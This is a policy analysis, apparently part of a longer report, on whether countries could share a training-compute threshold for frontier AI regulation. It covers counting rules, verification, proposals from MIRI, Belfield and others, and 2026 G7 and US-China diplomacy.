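The 10^26 threshold has supporters from both parties in Congress. In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The original version would have barred states from adding duties in areas such as audits and incident reporting, but a revision that Trahan outlined in November would let stronger state laws stand.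 *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. The American government opposes state rules, but the bill could put the old threshold into federal law.

The administration would probably have resisted a joint figure in 2026, though there is no public evidence that anyone asked it about one.

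### Which explanation has the best evidence?

1. **Function.** California's legislature wrote down what it wanted from a definition, and a compute figure provides it. The difference between a law and a pledge also applies to every one of the joint texts, and it accounts for the EU and South Korea, which behaved differently in the two settings. The weak point is that a pledge can contain a number too.

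2. **Timing.** For the Hiroshima code, the dates and the G7's own description of the code as provisional make this nearly as strong as function. It has almost no force for anything later.

3. **Participation.** The wish for more participants is on record for the OECD's framework, especially version 2.0, and explains why the OECD would not restrict it to developers above a compute threshold. It doesn't explain why the form never asks how much compute a developer used. For Seoul it is weak, and the claim that companies lobbied against a number has only motive and opportunity behind it.

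4. **Disagreement over the figure.** The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 is real, but no published account connects it to the wording of a joint text, and the lists drawn up in Seoul count against it. This ranking could change if governments released their drafts, because a quarrel over a number is the sort of thing that negotiators remove from the final version.

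## What would countries have to settle before sharing a figure?

Countries would have to agree on what a compute threshold is for before they could agree on a number. They would also have to settle which operations count, who checks the total and which countries need to join. Deciding which operations count is the easiest part, because the EU and the largest American developers already agree on most of the rules. Agreeing on a purpose is much harder. The thresholds now in law or proposed range from 10^22 to 10^26 operations, largely because they are meant to serve different purposes.

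### What the figure is for

A notification threshold can be badly placed without doing much harm, since the company behind a harmless model only has to fill in an unnecessary form. A testing threshold has to suit the regulator's staff capacity as well as the risk, because every model above it takes up evaluators' time. Erben and colleagues list this capacity among the factors that should determine the EU's figure. With a prohibition, mistakes in either direction are serious, because too high a figure lets somebody build the system the ban was meant to prevent and too low a figure outlaws useful work.

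The lowest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the reasoning behind the figures. MIRI would ban training at a scale that the EU regulates only lightly.

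| Training compute | What follows | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring | MIRI draft |
| Above 10^23 | Usually counts as a general-purpose model if it generates language, or images or video from text | European Commission guidelines |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibition | MIRI draft |
| Above 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | EU AI Act |
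| Above 10^26 | Mainly disclosure and incident reports | Three US state laws |

A model trained with 5 x 10^22 operations would normally be too small to count as general-purpose in the EU, but under MIRI's draft, its developer would need permission before starting the training run.

The European Commission chose its 10^23 figure partly because it couldn't draw up a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and wanted a condition that companies could easily check. The figure is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech still doesn't count as general-purpose. Countries could treat a shared figure the same way, as a presumption that a developer may rebut, but they would then have to agree on who hears the rebuttal.

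### Which operations count

The Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum brief both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and leave out recomputation. The repeated calculations in the earlier example would therefore not take a model past the EU's threshold.

The main gap is synthetic data, which a developer generates with one model to train another. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate it, including for samples the developer throws away, unless the data is publicly accessible. The Forum's brief has no rule on synthetic data.

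This can decide whether a model crosses 10^25. Suppose a company trains a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, C = 6ND, the main run takes

6 x (1.5 x 10^11) x (10^13) = 9 x 10^24 FLOP

Some of those tokens are synthetic. To get them, the company had an older model with 400 billion parameters write a trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, not 6:

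2 x (4 x 10^11) x (10^12) = 8 x 10^23 FLOP

After release, the company fine-tunes the new model on another 500 billion tokens to improve its reasoning:

6 x (1.5 x 10^11) x (5 x 10^11) = 4.5 x 10^23 FLOP

| What the company counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Main run only | 9.00 x 10^24 | No |
| Main run and fine-tuning | 9.45 x 10^24 | No |
| Main run and all synthetic data | 9.80 x 10^24 | No |
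| Main run, fine-tuning and only the synthetic data it kept | 9.53 x 10^24 | No |
| Main run, fine-tuning and all synthetic data | 1.025 x 10^25 | Yes |

The last row follows the EU's rules. A company following the Forum's brief could stop at the second row without breaking any of the brief's principles. The fine-tuning in this example adds 5% to the main run, which is modest by recent standards. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run.

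The company also crosses the threshold only after releasing the model. The European Commission expects developers to keep counting throughout a model's life and to notify it within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the Forum would instead have the developer report only the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months.

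The company could lower its EU total by publishing its synthetic data. It would then no longer have to count the compute used to generate that data, and the model's total would drop back to 9.45 x 10^24 FLOP. The Commission has a sensible reason for this exemption, since nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text, but the model would be exactly as capable as before. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind encourages developers to find methods that satisfy the rule while defeating its purpose.

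Distillation is a bigger loophole. The European Commission counts none of the teacher model's training compute towards the student's total. If another country counted some of it, the same student model could be above the threshold there and below it in the EU.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a company that reported 1.025 x 10^25 operations could have a true total anywhere from about 7.2 x 10^24 to 1.33 x 10^25. Every row of the table is within that range. Common counting rules would therefore make reports more consistent but do little to settle whether a model close to the threshold is above it. A model trained with 10^27 operations would still clearly be above it, and a shared threshold would mostly be for models of that size.

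### Who checks the total

A regulator has to check the totals that companies declare and find the training runs that they don't declare.

Erben and colleagues suggest that companies report two estimates of each total, one from the model's design and one from the hardware. Suppose a developer declares 9 x 10^24 operations based on the model's size and data, and its cloud provider's records show that it used 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. If each chip ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 1.28 x 10^25.

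The gap between the two estimates may have an innocent explanation, even though it looks bad for the developer. If the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed, the hardware total falls to 9 x 10^24 and the estimates match. The developer knows the real rate and the regulator probably doesn't, so the gap is a good reason to ask questions, but it can't prove that anyone cheated.

Finding undeclared runs is harder. Erben and colleagues list several methods: making cloud companies verify who their large customers are, keeping a register of big computing clusters, looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute, and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these would need cooperation between countries, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. Even within the EU, Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the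 right to see cloud companies' data.

The European Commission has some power over foreign developers. It can demand information from any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't help with models that a company trains abroad and never offers in the EU. For those, the EU would have to trust another government's checks, or an international body would have to do them.

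### Which countries have to join

What countries would have to settle depends on what the figure is for. An agreement on notification would be useful even if only the United States and the EU joined, since each would learn about more training runs and neither would lose anything to countries outside it. Under a prohibition, however, a single country with enough chips could stay out and train the models the others had given up.

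Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that the companies involved, which he puts at five to ten of the biggest firms, are few enough to manage. All of them depend on advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, while the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. This concentration would make an agreement easier to enforce, but it would also give the countries where those steps take place great power over other countries. Behrens, Janků and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, think that coherent international action is impossible without some major countries outside the G7, including China.

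### Proposals for international figures

MIRI, Belfield, and Behrens and colleagues all want international rules to take compute into account, but they disagree about how much of an agreement should depend on a numerical threshold.

MIRI would put the numbers in the agreement itself, though negotiators could change them later. Training a model with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal, as would using more than 10^23 to train an existing model further. People could keep using models from before the agreement, however large, and there could be exemptions for work such as safety tests and medical technology. MIRI's main reason for using compute is that nobody knows what a model can do until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. It sets the limit below the frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take.

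The main objection is that the same uncertainty undermines the figure. MIRI admits that it would be gambling that 10^24 operations are too few. It also expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and algorithms would keep improving during that time. MIRI cites an estimate that efficiency triples each year, but says more recent data suggest a much faster trend. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what now takes 9 x 10^24, more than twice the compute that MIRI attributes to DeepSeek-R1. At a sixfold rate, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, it would achieve what now takes 3.6 x 10^25. MIRI therefore proposes restricting research on better algorithms as well, but inspectors would find a new idea far harder to spot than a large data centre.

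Small clusters are another weakness. MIRI's draft would monitor only clusters larger than 16 H100 chips. MIRI calculates that 16 of these chips would need 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. By the same arithmetic, somebody with an unmonitored cluster of that size could cross the lower threshold of 10^22 in about a week. MIRI also concedes that even clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably.

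Belfield would start with national laws. He regarded 10^26 operations as the emerging standard in September 2024 and expected the figure to rise so that it covered only a few frontier models. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would bring the national systems into line and check them. Countries could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified their rules. That gives governments a strong reason to join, which all the voluntary texts lack.

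Belfield's proposal depends on chips remaining both scarce and necessary. He acknowledges that there would be much less reason to adopt it if scaling stopped working, or if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made large clusters less important. The politics may be an even bigger problem. A country that the agency refused to certify would see the agreement as both a safety rule and a trade weapon. Belfield also expected the agency to grow out of the AI summits and the network of safety institutes, but the summits have since turned to other subjects and the network now concentrates on measurement.

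On 22 May 2024, the same day as the Seoul ministerial statement, Behrens and colleagues published a proposal asking the G7 to back an International Compute Governance Consortium open to every country. Owners of large clusters would report where these are, how powerful they are and who uses them. The consortium would use these reports to set and regularly revise the thresholds above which training counts as high-risk. Behrens and colleagues gave no figure themselves. They wanted this arrangement because most safety work took place after a model existed and test results were hard to generalise.

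This sequence makes sense because governments would know how much computing power exists before they picked a threshold. It would also create a permanent office to maintain the threshold, and the G7 has no such office. Getting countries to hand over the data would be difficult, because a list of every large cluster, with its location and users, would be valuable to competitors and foreign militaries. Behrens and colleagues cited the American reporting rule for large clusters as a precedent, but President Trump revoked the executive order containing that rule eight months later.

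### Smaller agreements

Countries don't have to choose between a treaty and nothing. Three more limited agreements would each get around one of the obstacles.

| Agreement | Obstacle it avoids | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| A common counting method, with national figures | Choosing one number | The same model can have duties in one country and none in another |
| A common figure for notification only | Agreeing how much risk is acceptable | Choosing the number and keeping it up to date |
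| Shared capability thresholds | The weak link between compute and danger | Agreeing on tests and what the results mean |

A common counting method is the most achievable of the three. No government would have to change its threshold, and the existing rules overlap so much that negotiators could concentrate on synthetic data, distillation and error margins. The benefit would be modest. A company could calculate one total and compare it with every country's threshold, and governments could exchange comparable totals. Technical experts could do most of the work, so the agreement might not need ministers.

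Countries that shared a figure for notification could avoid arguing about which models are too dangerous, because crossing the threshold would not imply that a model is dangerous or safe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify regulators once they have committed the computing power, a few weeks before training starts, and report again when training ends and when the model is final. The early notice would contain the number and type of chips, the planned duration and a basic description of the model. It would give a regulator time to prepare, but would be of little use for judging risk because the model would not exist yet.

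Countries would still need to review the number regularly. Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, which is more often than G7 leaders meet. They also suggest a formula, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run took 5 x 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 x 10^25, and it would rise with larger runs without a new negotiation. But companies often keep their totals secret, so countries could disagree about the size of the largest known run.

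Shared capability thresholds would directly address what worries people. They would cover a small model that helped a novice make a weapon and exclude a large harmless one. But they would be the hardest of the three to apply, because two countries can use the same words and the same test and still disagree about a model, as the earlier laboratory test example showed. MIRI's objection also applies, because a capability threshold can only stop a company from releasing or further developing a dangerous model. By then the model exists and somebody can steal it.

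### What governments agreed in 2026

Governments do not appear to have put a compute threshold in any of the joint texts they agreed in 2026. They talked about comparing risk assessments, sharing test methods and warning each other about incidents.

Under France's presidency, the G7 digital ministers issued a declaration on 29 May that praised the revised OECD reporting framework as a way to make approaches to risk more coherent. They planned further talks that would include the OECD and members of the international evaluation network. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* describes the aim as a "mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks". This could eventually lead to shared capability thresholds, but it is not an agreement on a number of operations, and it would require even less of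 governments than common rules would.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (2026), from the June summit in Evian, has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss the technology's opportunities and risks, and cybersecurity experts to share information. South Korea, which has its own compute threshold, supported the statement as a partner country.

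Access to American models was a more immediate problem for the G7 leaders than thresholds. A week before their talks, Trump had told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, and the talks turned to a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access. Governments that fear losing access to American models are poorly placed to press Washington for limits on them.

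Rules in general had plenty of support in Evian, but nothing binding came of it. The Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* quotes Emmanuel Macron calling regulation "imperative" and Sam Altman of OpenAI telling leaders not to leave their responsibilities to companies like his. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI.

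The White House accord that six American companies signed in September has, as noted earlier, no threshold for acceptable risk.

The same month, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two governments' almost identical sentences side by side. The biggest difference is that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither sentence contains a number or a definition of an incident. The two countries will need some shared idea of which incidents are serious enough to report. That would be a kind of threshold, but it would apply only after something has gone wrong.

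G7 digital ministers met again, online, on 20 October. 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, reports that the meeting produced a chair's statement on frontier AI safety, with a high-level expert group as one option for further work. If ministers created such a group and kept it going, the G7 would at last have a body that could propose and revise a figure.

In November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI talks would cover best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. If the two governments didn't put such a short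 principle in writing, they are probably far from writing down a compute figure and the rules for counting it.

### The cases for and against expecting a shared figure

Countries could arrive at the same figure separately, which is the best reason to expect a shared one. South Korea and three American states already use 10^26, and Erben and colleagues advised the EU to move to that figure because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably don't pose systemic risks. The Commission can make that change without a new law. In February 2026, its internal list of priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

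But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Raising the threshold would also free every model between 10^25 and 10^26 from the presumption of systemic risk, just as the Commission has gained the power to enforce the rules. Better algorithms make models of that size more dangerous each year, so a regulator could reasonably decide to leave the threshold unchanged.

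The events of 2026 may also strengthen the case for a figure. Developers now publicly ask governments for rules, and a notification threshold is among the least burdensome rules a government could adopt. The FRONTIER Act would write a compute threshold of 10^26 into American federal law. If Congress passed it, American negotiators would have a domestic figure to defend abroad, as European negotiators already do.

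In Shenzhen, however, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. The G7 needs consensus, and American reservations have already weakened one of its texts this year, on the much less contentious subject of sustainable data centres, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. By the usual rotation, the United States will take over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and have the most influence over its agenda.

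A joint text therefore looks unlikely to include a number in the next year or two, even if national figures keep converging. Matching national laws would give companies most of the practical benefit of a shared threshold. But those laws would not oblige any country to consult the others before changing its figure, and they would leave out China and any other country without such a law.
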